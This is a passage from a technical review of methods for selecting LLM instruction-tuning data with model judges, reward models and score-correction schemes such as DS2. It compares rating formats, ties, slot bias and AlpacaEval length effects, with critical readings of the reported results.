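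SelectIT's cost advantage is clearer. It reads one set of probabilities without generating a full reply, so rating the pool took under six hours on four graphics processors and cost about $27. Liu and colleagues estimated $52 and 19 hours for ChatGPT, and almost $2,900 for GPT-4.

### A model that rates its own candidate data

The selection methods so far start with an existing set of instruction-response pairs. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, started with web pages and had a model write an instruction for each passage. To build that model, they trained LLaMA on 3,200 human-written pairs to predict the instruction from the response. A passage about pruning roses might get the instruction "How should I prune roses?" The model produced 502,133 candidate pairs, many of them bad because the passage was a poor answer or the instruction didn't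 fit.

A second LLaMA model, trained on the same 3,200 pairs in the normal order, rated every candidate on a five-point scale. Li and colleagues trained a new model on the human-written pairs and the highest-rated candidates, had it rate all the candidates again, and trained the final model on the candidates it selected. In this second round, a threshold of 4 kept 195,043 candidates, and the strictest threshold kept 41,821, about 8% of the total.

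They then trained 7B models on increasing numbers of candidates and measured win rates against text-davinci-003, with GPT-4 as the evaluation judge. The model improved with more highly rated candidates but not with more unfiltered ones. At the same size, the unfiltered set serves much like a random baseline, so this is good evidence that the ratings helped. The selection judge was a LLaMA model trained on human-written pairs, not on GPT-4's outputs. The strictest filter did not simply pick the longest responses, since those it kept averaged 1,663 characters, compared with 1,722 for all candidates.

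The final 65B model won 83.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 1, ahead of two other LLaMA models not trained on a stronger model's outputs, Guanaco (71.8%) and LIMA (62.7%). Guanaco was trained on 9,000 examples from the same source as the 3,200 human-written pairs, and LIMA on 1,000 examples from other sources. Neither was trained on the web candidates, filtered or unfiltered, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. The selected candidates were used alongside the human-written pairs, and on their own they did no better than the same number of human-written pairs.

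A model can usefully rate data for its own training, even though Li and colleagues report that the raters were not very precise when checked against 250 examples labelled by one of the team. Noticing that a web passage doesn't answer a question is probably much easier than ranking two competent answers, and the candidates contained many such mismatches, so even a weak judge could remove many bad examples. Filtering a pool of fluent responses from a strong model would be harder.

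### Reward models as selectors

A reward model takes an instruction and a response and outputs a number. Developers usually train it on comparisons in which people chose the better of two responses, and often use it to steer later training. It is cheap to run as a selection judge, and its continuous scores avoid the ties that ChatGPT's half-point ratings produced.

Du, Zong and Zhang (2023), in *MoDS*, used a small open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. It gave 6.44 to a sound definition of economics and −3.09 to the claim that 2³ + 3² is 11 (it is 17). Du and colleagues applied it to 214,526 pairs from six datasets and kept those that scored above 1. From these they chose 1,000 with the k-center greedy algorithm, which repeatedly adds the instruction farthest from everything already chosen:

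next pair = the i that maximizes min over chosen j of d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here d is the distance between two instructions' vectors. The algorithm favors unusual instructions, whereas DEITA only avoids repetition. Without the reward threshold, the algorithm might select garbled or meaningless instructions, since these are also far from everything else.

Du and colleagues then trained LLaMA-2 7B on the 1,000 pairs and had it answer every instruction that had passed the threshold. If the reward model scored the new answer below −1, they treated the instruction as one LLaMA still needed to be trained on. They chose 3,000 of these instructions, again with k-center, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on all 4,000 pairs. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, this model did better than one trained on the full set of 214,526 pairs.

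They also tried the method on the Alpaca pool with 1,000 pairs in total. On the 730 test prompts that Chen and colleagues used for AlpaGasus, the new model won 415 comparisons and lost 130 against a model trained on the full pool, a winning score of 1.39. AlpaGasus scored 1.10 on those prompts with the same base model and nine times as many pairs. The gap is wide, though the comparison is rough because GPT-4 was given different judging prompts in the two evaluations.

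It isn't clear that the reward scores explain the result. When Du and colleagues chose 1,000 pairs at random from those above the reward threshold, the model did much worse than when they used k-center. It also did worse when they chose all 4,000 pairs by k-center, without looking for weak answers. They don't report a version without the threshold, so its own contribution is unknown.

### Combining the scores of many models

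Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CrowdSelect*, used a pool in which each of 100,000 instructions has answers from 19 models, with scores from reward models. They computed three quantities for each instruction:

- Difficulty is the average score of the answers, multiplied by −1.
- Separability is the variance of the scores. Scores of 2, 8 and 8 have a variance of 8, while scores of 6, 6 and 6 have a variance of 0.
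- Stability is the rank correlation between a model's size and its score, averaged over five families of models. It is high when larger models give better answers.

CrowdSelect puts the three measures on a common scale and adds them with weights of 1, 1 and 2. It sorts the instructions into 10 clusters by topic and takes the same number from each, so that no topic dominates. It then pairs each selected instruction with its highest-scoring answer for training. Unlike AlpaGasus, CrowdSelect uses a difficulty measure that favors instructions most models answer badly. This risks selecting instructions that have no good answer. Two of the five instructions with the highest difficulty scores are equations with no solution.

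Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 85.5 on Arena-Hard and 7.10 on MT-Bench after training on 1,000 pairs chosen this way, compared with 74.8 and 6.36 for random pairs. The judge was DeepSeek-V3 and the Arena-Hard opponent was a small Llama model, so the scores aren't comparable with the public leaderboard. The random baseline also picked one of the 19 answers at random, while CrowdSelect used the best one, so some of the gain may come from better answers rather than better instructions.

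Other results in the paper suggest that the three quantities matter less than the clusters. Training on random picks from 10 clusters gave a score of 80.9 on Arena-Hard, more than halfway from the random baseline to the full method, and random picks from 30 clusters gave 83.2. When Li and colleagues reversed the signs of difficulty and separability, so that the method preferred easy instructions on which models agreed, the score was still 84.8. They also chose the weights after comparing nine combinations on these same benchmarks, which probably inflates the scores of the chosen combination.

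Li and colleagues also tested reward scores more directly, using a form of fine-tuning that updates few weights. They trained models on the pairs that each of three reward models scored highest and lowest. On Arena-Hard, the highest-scoring pairs gave between 77 and 83, the lowest gave between 53 and 58, and random pairs gave 74. Reward models seem to be much better at identifying harmful data than at finding data that beats a random sample. Ratings from a prompted DeepSeek model separated good data from bad less well. With full fine-tuning, the 1,000 pairs it rated highest gave 77.6 on Arena-Hard and 6.05 on MT-Bench, and the 1,000 it rated lowest gave 76.9 and 6.07, although Li and colleagues also used a DeepSeek model as the evaluation judge.

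### Judge filters in laboratories' training reports

Large developers have used similar filters. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes two judges for selecting instruction data. One was a reward model, which passed pairs scoring in the top quarter. The other was an earlier version of Llama 3, which rated general English data on a three-point scale for accuracy, instruction following and tone, and passed only pairs with the top rating. The two judges often disagreed. Meta kept a pair if either judge passed it, because this rule caught the largest share of good examples in an internal test. However, a mistake by either judge can let in a bad pair.

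Meta also scored difficulty, partly by counting the separate intentions in a prompt. It then grouped similar conversations, sorted each group by quality score multiplied by difficulty score, and kept a conversation only if it wasn't too similar to those already chosen. This procedure is very close to DEITA's.

The difficulty score addresses a problem Meta found when filtering code. Llama 3 gave each response one point for correctness and one for style, and Meta at first kept only responses with both. Benchmark results got worse because the filter removed a disproportionate number of hard prompts, which are less likely to get flawless answers. Meta then revised answers to the hardest prompts until they passed. This is evidence that a strict quality filter can hurt results, but Meta's account of these filters doesn't include benchmark scores with and without them, so the size of the effect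 is unknown.

Filtering by reward score can also change a dataset's subject matter. *Fixing It in Post* (2025), a study of open training datasets, examined the Tülu collection of instruction data, using a reward model to score single-turn examples and a Llama 3.3 70B judge to rate longer conversations from 0 to 5. Many creative writing, brainstorming and advice examples had very low reward scores, so keeping only single-turn examples that scored above 0 or 1 would leave mostly mathematics and coding. This prediction is based on the distribution of scores, which doesn't show whether training on the remaining examples would produce a better model. In the Alpaca pool, by contrast, filtering by ChatGPT's ratings removed a disproportionate share of the code. Ranking examples only against others in the same category would preserve the mix of subjects, similar to how CrowdSelect uses clusters.

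## How rating formats and rating errors change what is selected

Two studies tested whether finer or more accurate ratings than those used for AlpaGasus select better data, and neither found a clear improvement. They tested this more directly than the combined methods described so far because they changed only the scores in the selection process. In the first, changing only the format of a judge's answers replaced most of the selected examples, but no format reliably produced better models than another. In the second, correcting the judge's errors raised average benchmark scores by less than a point, which is within the variation between training runs.

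### Five formats for the same judge

Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, took 4,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which several models answer each prompt and GPT-4 scores the answers. This gave them a pool of 15,406 responses, or just under four per prompt. Three selection judges (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B) scored the whole pool in five formats:

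- Binary: the judge accepts or rejects the response.
- 1–5: the judge rates it from very poor to excellent.
- 0–100: the judge rates it from unusable to flawless.
- Anchored: the judge compares it with one fixed response to the same prompt, called the anchor, and picks one of five verdicts, from much better to much worse.
- Tournament: the judge compares every pair of responses to a prompt once, and a response's score is its average chance of winning.

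The prompts for the first three formats differed only in the final instruction. The judges gave their verdicts without writing any reasoning, and always output the most probable token. Gondara and colleagues had no human ratings to check the verdicts against, so they measured agreement with GPT-4's scores. They avoid calling this accuracy, because GPT-4's scores also determined the anchors and the responses used later to evaluate the trained models.

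### Ties and effective levels

A filter uses scores to put responses in order. When two responses have the same score, it has to choose between them at random, so the number of ties matters more than the number of scores on the scale. Gondara and colleagues summarize this with a quantity called D₂:

D₂ = 1 / (probability that two randomly chosen responses have the same score)

D₂ is the number of equally used scores that would give the same probability of a tie between two responses. If a judge uses five scores equally often, two responses tie one time in five and D₂ is 5. If it gives 80% of responses a 4 and the rest a 5, the tie probability is 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68, and D₂ is 1/0.68, or about 1.5.

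The table gives the range across the three judges. The last column shows how often the judge's top response to a prompt was also GPT-4's top response, or one of them if GPT-4 had a tie. A random choice would match 36% of the time.

| Format | Possible scores | Effective levels (D₂) | Prompts with a tie for the top score | Top response matches GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 2 | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% | 48–51% |
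| 1–5 | 5 | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% | 48–58% |
| 0–100 | 101 | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% | 54–62% |
| Anchored | 5 | 2.7–3.9 | 23–67% | 40–53% |
| Tournament | Many | 13.8–27.7 | 4–10% | 38–54% |

The 0–100 scale has twenty times as many scores as the 1–5 scale, but judges' ratings on it had only two to three times as many effective levels. No judge used more than 37 of the 101 scores. DeepSeek gave multiples of five 99.6% of the time, and four scores (85, 75, 45 and 65) made up 70% of its ratings. With a binary verdict, the filter picked at random among tied responses for more than three-quarters of the prompts.

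The rating format explained 97% of the variation in tie probability, and the choice of judge explained 0.4%. This is partly because a judge with only two possible verdicts must tie at least half of all pairs. Developers can reduce ties by using the judge's token probabilities instead of its single most probable answer, as SelectIT does, but switching to a better judge won't fix the problem.

Switching scales can also change which responses pass a fixed threshold. Kim, Kim and colleagues (*Same Judgment, Different Scores*, 2026) had GPT-5-mini rate the same answers on 13 scales and converted all the ratings to a range of 0 to 100. On the other scales, 14.2% of ratings differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0–5 scale. Answers to Arena-Hard prompts averaged 97.4 on the 0–5 scale and 93.3 on the 0–100 scale, so a threshold of 4.5 out of 5 is not equivalent to 90 out of 100. Some of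 this variation is probably noise. On a scale from 0.74 to 1.48, 28.8% of the Arena-Hard ratings differed by more than 10 points in one test but only 13.8% in another.

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that human and LLM ratings agreed best on a 0–5 scale, while in the UltraFeedback experiment the 0–100 scale matched GPT-4's top choice most often. These results are compatible because the paper measured whether people and models gave the same number, but a filter only needs the better response to get the higher number.

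### A measure of agreement that hides ties

Researchers often check a judge's ranking with Kendall's τ, which has several versions. All of them take every pair of responses and subtract the number that the judge orders wrongly (D) from the number it orders correctly (C). They differ in what they divide by:

τa = (C − D) / n₀

τb = (C − D) / √((n₀ − n₁)(n₀ − n₂))

Here n₀ is the number of pairs, n₁ is the number the judge ties, and n₂ is the number the reference ranking ties. A judge that ties many pairs has a smaller τb divisor, which raises its score.

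Suppose the correct ranking of three responses, best first, is a, b, c, and a binary judge accepts a and b but rejects c. The judge orders two of the three pairs correctly (a over c, and b over c) and ties the third, so τa is 2/3 and τb is 2 / √(2 × 3), or about 0.82. If the filter keeps one response, it has to choose between a and b at random, so it picks the best one only half the time.

Suppose another judge never ties, and ranks a and b above c but in random order. Half the time it gets all three pairs right and scores 1. The other half it gets two right and one wrong and scores 1/3. Its average is 2/3 on both measures. This judge leads to the same selections as the binary judge, and τa scores the two equally. τb scores the binary judge higher because that judge ties a and b, leaving the filter to break the tie at random.

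The choice between τa and τb reversed the ranking of formats in the UltraFeedback experiment. Under DeepSeek, the binary format had the highest τb (0.55, compared with 0.52 for the 0–100 scale) and the lowest τa (0.22, compared with 0.38). *Ties Matter* (2023) had already criticized how τ handles ties in comparisons of automatic measures of text quality, and proposed counting the share of pairs that a measure correctly orders or correctly ties. For selection, Gondara and colleagues recommend τa or the rate at which the judge finds the top response.

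### Judges that favor a slot

The tournament had the fewest ties, but its top choices matched GPT-4's less often than those of the 0–100 scale. One reason is that the judges favored whichever response was in a particular position. To measure this, Gondara and colleagues had each judge repeat 500 anchored comparisons with the two responses swapped. They turned the verdicts into numbers from −2 to +2, where a positive number favors the response in the first slot. A real preference for one response changes sign when the responses trade places, while a preference for a slot does not:

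first verdict = q + b

swapped verdict = −q + b

Half the difference between the two verdicts, q, measures the preference for the response, and their average, b, measures the preference for the first slot. If the verdict is +1 when the response comes first and 0 when the order is swapped, q and b are both 0.5.

DeepSeek and Qwen favored the second slot, with an average b of −0.33, while Nemotron strongly favored the first, at +0.89. Some comparisons paired a response with an exact copy of itself, where the only sensible verdict is a tie. Nemotron gave a tie in just 42% of these, and Qwen in 99.6%. Qwen still favored the second slot when the responses differed, so testing a judge on identical copies can miss a slot bias.

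The tournament made the problem worse because it compared each pair only once and always put the earlier-listed response in the first slot. Among prompts with four responses, DeepSeek's scores selected the last one listed 45% of the time, and Nemotron's selected the first one 68% of the time. Without a slot bias, both figures should be about 25%. Running every comparison in both orders would remove most of this bias but would double the number of comparisons.

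### What happened to the trained models

Gondara and colleagues then used DeepSeek's scores to select training data. For each format, they kept the highest-scoring response to every prompt, then selected the top 10%, 25% or 50% of those responses (400, 1,000 or 2,000 examples). They did the same for the longest responses and for random ones. They trained three models on each dataset and three on the full pool, for a total of 66. All were based on Qwen3-4B and trained by a method that updates few weights.

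The models answered 300 new prompts. Four evaluation judges compared each answer, in both orders, with the response that GPT-4 had rated highest for that prompt. A model got 1 point for winning both times, 0 for losing both times and half a point otherwise. The table shows how much selection raised the average score over the random baseline at 50% retention. A gain of 0.09 is equivalent to nine more wins per 100 prompts. An asterisk marks gains that were statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

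| Format | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Grok 4.20 | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0.048* | 0.086* | 0.082* | 0.026 |
| 1–5 | 0.099* | 0.087* | 0.110* | 0.054* |
| 0–100 | 0.080* | 0.088* | 0.091* | 0.038* |
| Anchored | 0.093* | 0.086* | 0.084* | 0.049* |
| Tournament | 0.064* | 0.053 | 0.058* | 0.047* |

This is good evidence that judge-based selection beat random selection on this pool. Only one of the four evaluation judges comes from the same company as the selection judge, and the gains under Grok were about as large. The selected data didn't make the models' answers much longer, and adjusting statistically for length and formatting changed the gains by less than 0.02. The 1–5 format also beat selection by length under three judges. That comparison is not entirely fair to selection by length, because training capped response length, which truncated 11% to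 25% of the examples in the longest-response datasets.

The advantage over random data was less certain with fewer examples. At 25% retention, the 1–5 and 0–100 formats beat the random baseline under three judges, but at 10% no format beat it under more than two. The models trained on 400 selected examples were mostly a little better than those trained on all 15,406, but training on 400 random examples also came within 0.02 of training on the full pool. As in the AlpaGasus experiment, much of the data seems to have been unnecessary.

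The formats chose very different examples. At 50% retention, two formats' datasets had an average overlap of 0.15 (the number of shared examples divided by the number that appear in either dataset), so they shared about 520 of their 2,000 examples. Two random datasets built the same way would share about 260. At 10% retention, the overlap was only 0.02, barely above chance.

Despite these differences, no format beat another under more than one evaluation judge. However, the experiment could have missed a considerable difference between formats. With 300 prompts and three training runs, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.03 to 0.05, and its confidence intervals ruled out only differences larger than 0.064 to 0.113, depending on the judge. By comparison, the whole gain from selection was about 0.04 to 0.11 for the formats that beat random under all four judges. The binary format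 may be worse than the 1–5 format, since it scored lower in all 12 combinations of judge and retention rate, but those results aren't independent because the four judges assessed the same models.

Gondara and colleagues suggest that many different selections are good enough to beat random data. Perhaps the main benefit comes from filtering out poor responses, which even a coarse score can do. Reward models showed a similar pattern in the CrowdSelect experiments. Filtering out poor responses may also be why small scorers can match large ones. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) filtered training data with a small classifier built on the internal activations of Qwen3-1.7B. Models trained on its selections did about as well as those trained on DeepSeek-V3's, and both filters beat random selection.

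The UltraFeedback experiment was also limited to one pool and one base model, and it trained only on DeepSeek's selections. The judge could choose among about four responses to each prompt, while most instruction datasets have only one, so the gains may not carry over to ordinary filtering. The experiment didn't compare the trained models with the original Qwen3-4B, so the results don't show whether training on the selected data improved the model at all.

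### Estimating a judge's errors from neighboring examples

A finer scale doesn't help when the judge gives the wrong rating, and developers rarely have correct ratings to check against. *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems* (Pang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) presents DS2, a method that aims to estimate and correct rating errors without correct ratings for comparison.

DS2 describes a judge's errors with a score transition matrix, T. Each entry is the probability that the judge gives score j to an example whose true score is i:

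Tᵢⱼ = P(rated j | truly i)

With scores from 0 to 5, the matrix has six rows and six columns. A perfect judge's matrix would have 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere.

To estimate the matrix, DS2 converts every example into a vector and finds its two nearest neighbors. It assumes that all three examples have the same true score and that the judge's errors on them are independent. If the true scores are the same but the judge's ratings differ, at least one rating must be wrong.

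A case with only two scores shows how this works. Suppose 40% of examples truly deserve a high score. The judge rates 70% of these high, but also gives a high rating to 10% of the examples that deserve a low one. The matrix is then:

| | Rated low | Rated high |
|---|---|---|
| Truly low | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Truly high | 0.3 | 0.7 |

DS2 doesn't know any of these numbers, but it can count how often neighbors get high ratings together:

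- One example rated high: m₁ = 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.34
- An example and one neighbor both rated high: m₂ = 0.4 × 0.7² + 0.6 × 0.1² = 0.202
- All three rated high: m₃ = 0.4 × 0.7³ + 0.6 × 0.1³ = 0.1378

This gives three equations for three unknowns. The two unknown probabilities in the "rated high" column are the solutions of x² − sx + t = 0, where:

s = (m₃ − m₁m₂) / (m₂ − m₁²) = 0.8

t = s × m₁ − m₂ = 0.07

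The solutions are 0.7 and 0.1. If the judge is more likely to give a high rating to a good example than to a bad one, 0.7 is the probability that a truly high example is rated high, and 0.1 is the probability that a truly low one is. The share of truly high examples is then (0.34 − 0.1) / (0.7 − 0.1), or 0.4. With six scores there are more unknowns, and DS2 solves for them numerically.

The matrix shows how many ratings are wrong, but not which ones. In a pool of 1,000 examples, the judge in this case would rate 340 high, and 60 of those would truly be low. DS2 therefore ranks the 340 by how well each rating agrees with the neighbors' ratings, treats the 60 that agree least as errors, and replaces each with the score its neighbors indicate. In practice it makes fewer changes, because 3 is often the most common rating and matching the neighbors would otherwise lower too many good examples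 to 3.

### Results with raw and corrected scores

Pang and colleagues combined five datasets, including the Alpaca pool, into one of about 300,000 examples. Three selection judges rated each example for rarity, complexity and informativeness, and gave an overall score. DS2 corrected these scores and sorted the examples by the result, breaking ties in favor of the most unusual ones. The top 10,000, or 3.3% of the total, became the training data.

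The table shows average scores on five benchmarks: MMLU, BBH, TruthfulQA, school mathematics problems and a multilingual reading test. Small models trained as judges score TruthfulQA, and the other four have answer keys. The "raw" column shows results for the same selection method without the corrections.

| Base model | Selection judge | Raw scores | Corrected scores | Random 10,000 | Full pool |
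|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 59.2 | 60.2 | 57.4 | 57.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o-mini | 60.2 | 61.4 | 57.4 | 57.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 60.7 | 61.1 | 57.4 | 57.7 |
| Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 50.0 | 51.1 | 49.3 | 50.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPT-4o-mini | 51.5 | 52.0 | 49.3 | 50.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 51.4 | 51.4 | 49.3 | 50.6 |
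| LLaMA-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35.5 | 37.4 | 35.8 | 38.0 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | GPT-4o-mini | 36.1 | 36.6 | 35.8 | 38.0 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 37.7 | 38.0 | 35.8 | 38.0 |

Selection with corrected scores beat the random baseline in every comparison, by 0.8 to 4.0 points. Raw scores already gave much of that gain, and correction added about 0.8 points on average. With LLaMA-2-7B, no selected subset beat the full pool, which weakens the claim that 3.3% of the data is better than all of it.

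Correction seems to have narrowed the gap between judges. For Llama-3.1-8B, results from the three sets of raw scores differed by up to 1.5 points, and results from the corrected scores by up to 1.2. Mistral's corrected scores also produced a better model than GPT-4o-mini's raw ones, so a small open judge might replace a commercial one. But even before correction, the quality of the judge did not clearly determine the results. Pang and colleagues estimated that Mistral made more errors than GPT-4o-mini, yet its raw scores gave a better result on two of the three base models.

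An average gain can come almost entirely from one benchmark, which is a reason for caution. Selecting data with GPT-4o-mini's corrected scores raised Llama-3.1-8B's average by 1.2 points, but 1.1 of those came from eleven more correct answers on a set of 200 mathematics problems. The benefit of correction was more consistent across selection methods. Pang and colleagues also tried the corrected scores with selection rules based on AlpaGasus and DEITA. Across these rules and DS2, correction raised the average in 15 of 18 comparisons on the two newer base models, lowered it in two and made no difference in one. The average gain was about 0.7 points.

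They also compared the models with ones trained on the full pool, using the 80 Vicuna questions and GPT-4o-mini as the evaluation judge. Correction raised the adjusted win rate in three of six cases and left it unchanged in two. In the sixth, where GPT-4o-mini had also selected the data for Llama-3.1-8B, the rate fell from 75.4% to 71.9%.

Such results can vary considerably by chance. In a later study, *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) used a pool built from the same five datasets and trained some models twice, changing only the random seed. Two Mistral-7B models trained on the full pool had averages almost 4 points apart, and two Llama-3.1-8B models differed by nearly 2. Both gaps are larger than the typical gain from correction. DS2's results come from single training runs, except for the random baseline, so a one-point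 difference in a single row is weak evidence of a real effect.

Yang and colleagues also trained models separately on the upper and lower halves of the score range, using GPT-4o-mini scores corrected by DS2. Examples scoring 3 to 5 gave averages of 50.3 for Mistral-7B and 56.0 for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 45.7 and 51.8 for examples scoring 0 to 2. These gaps of more than 4 points suggest that the scores contain useful information, though the comparison isn't perfectly fair because the low-scoring set left out code, tables and other examples that depend on their layout. Removing low-scoring data didn't help Llama-3.1-8B, which did slightly worse when trained on the high-scoring examples than on the full pool.

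### Do similar texts deserve similar scores?

DS2 assumes that an example and its nearest neighbors have the same true score, and some of the published examples support this. Three near-identical requests for three uses of artificial intelligence, all with similar answers, got scores of 4, 3 and 1 from GPT-4o-mini. If the scores measure quality, at least two of these must be wrong, and averaging over neighbors is a sensible way to correct them.

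In other cases, neighbors on the same subject do differ in task or in the depth of their answers. GPT-4o-mini gave a 2 to an example that asks for the color of Mars and answers "Rusty Red." It gave a 5 to the nearest neighbor, which asks the same question but answers in a full sentence that mentions the planet's nickname. The next nearest neighbor asks the model to write a multiple-choice question about Mars.

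The assumption is weakest for correctness. "The capital of Tanzania is Dodoma" and "The capital of Tanzania is Dar es Salaam" are nearly the same text, so their vectors are likely to be close, although only one is true. Tests of embedding models, which produce these vectors, suggest that this is a common problem:

- *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested whether 13 models could find the text with the right numerical detail. They succeeded 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.
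- In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026), the similarity between vectors depended more on how numbers were written than on their values in 19 of 24 models.
- *Sentence Smith* (2025) found that models often miss the change in meaning when a sentence is negated or a word is replaced with its opposite.

Pang and colleagues acknowledge that a small change in wording can reverse a text's meaning. But they argue that their scores cover rarity and informativeness as well as correctness, and that the matrix is an average over the whole pool, so a few bad neighbors won't affect it much. Averaging limits the effect of bad neighbors on the estimate of how many ratings are wrong, but not on the individual corrections, because each correction depends on the neighbors of one example.

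They also tested the assumption by measuring how far each example's score was from its neighbors' scores. Before correction, the average gap was at most 1 for 81% of examples rated by GPT-4o-mini and 58% of those rated by Llama. After correction, these shares rose to 82.5% and 79%. But DS2 replaces scores that disagree with their neighbors, so agreement should improve whether or not the new scores are right.

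Some of DS2's score corrections are hard to defend as corrections of quality. DS2 lowered the score of one example from 5 to 1, although the response properly adds punctuation to a Bible verse, as asked. It made the same change to an example that asks which language a passage is in, where the response correctly answers "French." These changes make sense only if the score measures how rich or unusual an example is. DS2 also lowered the score of a response that got a singer's first name wrong, an error the judge had missed.

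DS2 also assumes that one matrix describes the judge's errors on every kind of text. *Where LLM Annotators Fail* (2026) tested a similar assumption on a task where a language model sorted items into categories and the right answers were known. On one dataset, a single matrix predicted that the model would label items in a certain category correctly 64.7% of the time. The true figure was 21.6% in the hardest group of similar items and 81.0% in the easiest. If LLM judges' errors vary in the same way, DS2 will correct too few ratings on difficult subjects and too many on easy ones. Pang and colleagues call DS2's assumption strong and suggest estimating separate matrices for different groups.

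### When more accurate judgments don't train better models

Reinforcement learning tests more directly whether better judgments lead to better models. A model writes several answers to a question, a judge scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (September 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues measured both how accurate the judges were and how well models performed after training with the judges' scores.

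The judge checked each answer against a list of criteria written for that question. In one version it marked each criterion true or false, and in the other it rated each from 0 to 10. With four equally weighted criteria, true-or-false marks allow only 5 different total scores, while ratings allow 41. The algorithm learns from differences in score among eight answers to the same question, so it learns nothing when all eight tie. Ratings reduced ties in all eight combinations of model, judge and subject.

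Models trained with the 0–10 ratings did better than those trained with true-or-false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons, which could easily be chance. With the stronger of the two judges, GPT-OSS-20B, they did better in seven of eight. But when Zhang and colleagues checked that judge against three stronger models, its ratings were less accurate than its verdicts in all four settings. The ratings seem to have helped because they gave different scores to more of the answers. The evidence isn't conclusive, since many of the gains were small and accuracy had to be calculated differently for the two formats.

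In other parts of the study, the more accurate judging formats also tended to produce better models. Having the judge give its verdict before its explanation produced the best model after training in 12 of 16 cases and the highest judge accuracy in five of eight. Checking all the criteria in a single call usually made the judge less accurate and the trained models slightly worse.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy as the share of answer pairs that a reward model puts in the right order. Accuracy alone isn't enough, because a reward model could order every pair correctly while giving all the answers almost the same score. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to improve a model by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the average variance of the reward model's scores across the likely answers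 of the model being trained. If V falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time grows tenfold. In a simplified setting, they also proved that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a model far more slowly than a very inaccurate one.

A data selection filter sorts examples by score and keeps the top ones, so a gap of 1 point between two scores has the same effect as a gap of 50. Exact ties still matter, because they make the filter choose at random. The UltraFeedback experiment did not test whether a less accurate selection judge leads to a worse model. A simple test would be to train a model on the selections of Nemotron, which agreed with GPT-4 the least of the three judges.

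## AlpacaEval results and the part played by response length

Chen and colleagues published AlpaGasus before AlpacaEval 2.0 existed, so their evidence came from head-to-head comparisons. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) later used AlpacaEval 2.0 to test selecting data by ChatGPT's ratings. Models trained on the 1,000 highest-rated pairs beat models trained on the whole pool in three of four cases, but chance could explain the margins. Training on the 1,000 longest responses, which needs no judge, worked about as well or better. This could be because AlpacaEval favors length regardless of content, or because longer answers tend to contain more of what people want.

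### Ratings and length compared

Zhao and colleagues selected data from two pools, Alpaca and Evol-Instruct. ChatGPT produced Evol-Instruct's 70,000 pairs by rewriting Alpaca's instructions over four rounds into more complex or varied ones and then answering them. From each pool, Zhao and colleagues took the 1,000 pairs that ChatGPT scored highest and the 1,000 with the longest responses. They also trained models on LIMA, whose makers picked 750 examples from web forums and similar sites and wrote 250 themselves.

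The table shows raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 in percent, with the average length of the model's answers in characters in brackets.

| Pool and base model | Full pool | Highest-rated 1,000 | Longest 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, Llama-2-7B | 2.74 (586) | 2.69 (745) | 3.16 (1,810) |
| Alpaca, Mistral-7B | 3.42 (450) | 4.91 (502) | 7.13 (937) |
| Alpaca, Llama-2-13B | 3.90 (556) | 4.87 (540) | 4.80 (1,104) |
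| Evol-Instruct, Llama-2-7B | 3.44 (850) | 4.32 (1,156) | 4.09 (1,866) |

LIMA's 1,000 hand-picked examples scored 2.74 with Llama-2-7B, 6.76 with Mistral and 5.64 with Llama-2-13B, so they did not clearly beat the longest responses from a much cruder pool.

Training on the two selected datasets used the same settings, with 15 passes over the data and a limit of 2,048 tokens per example. Training on the full pools used three passes (five for Llama-2-13B), a different learning-rate schedule and a limit of 512 tokens per example. A gap in results between a selected dataset and the full pool may therefore partly reflect these settings.

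On the Alpaca pool, response length explains little of the improvement from selecting data by ChatGPT's ratings. With Llama-2-13B, the model trained on highly rated pairs scored higher than the full-pool model even though its answers were slightly shorter. With Mistral, training on highly rated pairs made answers only 52 characters longer. On Evol-Instruct, however, selecting by rating made answers about a third longer.

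### Which gaps exceed the sampling error

A different set of 805 prompts would have given somewhat different win rates. If every verdict were a clear win or loss, the standard error of a win rate p would be:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / 805)

The binomial standard error is 1.6 points for Vicuna-13B's 70.4% on AlpacaEval 1, which matches the figure in AlpacaEval's documentation. It is 0.6 points at a win rate of 3% and 0.9 points at 7%. Verdicts in version 2.0 can be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the true error there should be somewhat smaller.

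The error of the gap between two models' scores combines the errors of both scores. For Mistral, the error is 0.64 points for the model trained on the full pool and 0.76 for the model trained on highly rated pairs, so the error of the gap is √(0.64² + 0.76²), or about 1.0. This calculation treats the two sets of verdicts as independent. Both models answered the same prompts, so the real error is probably smaller.

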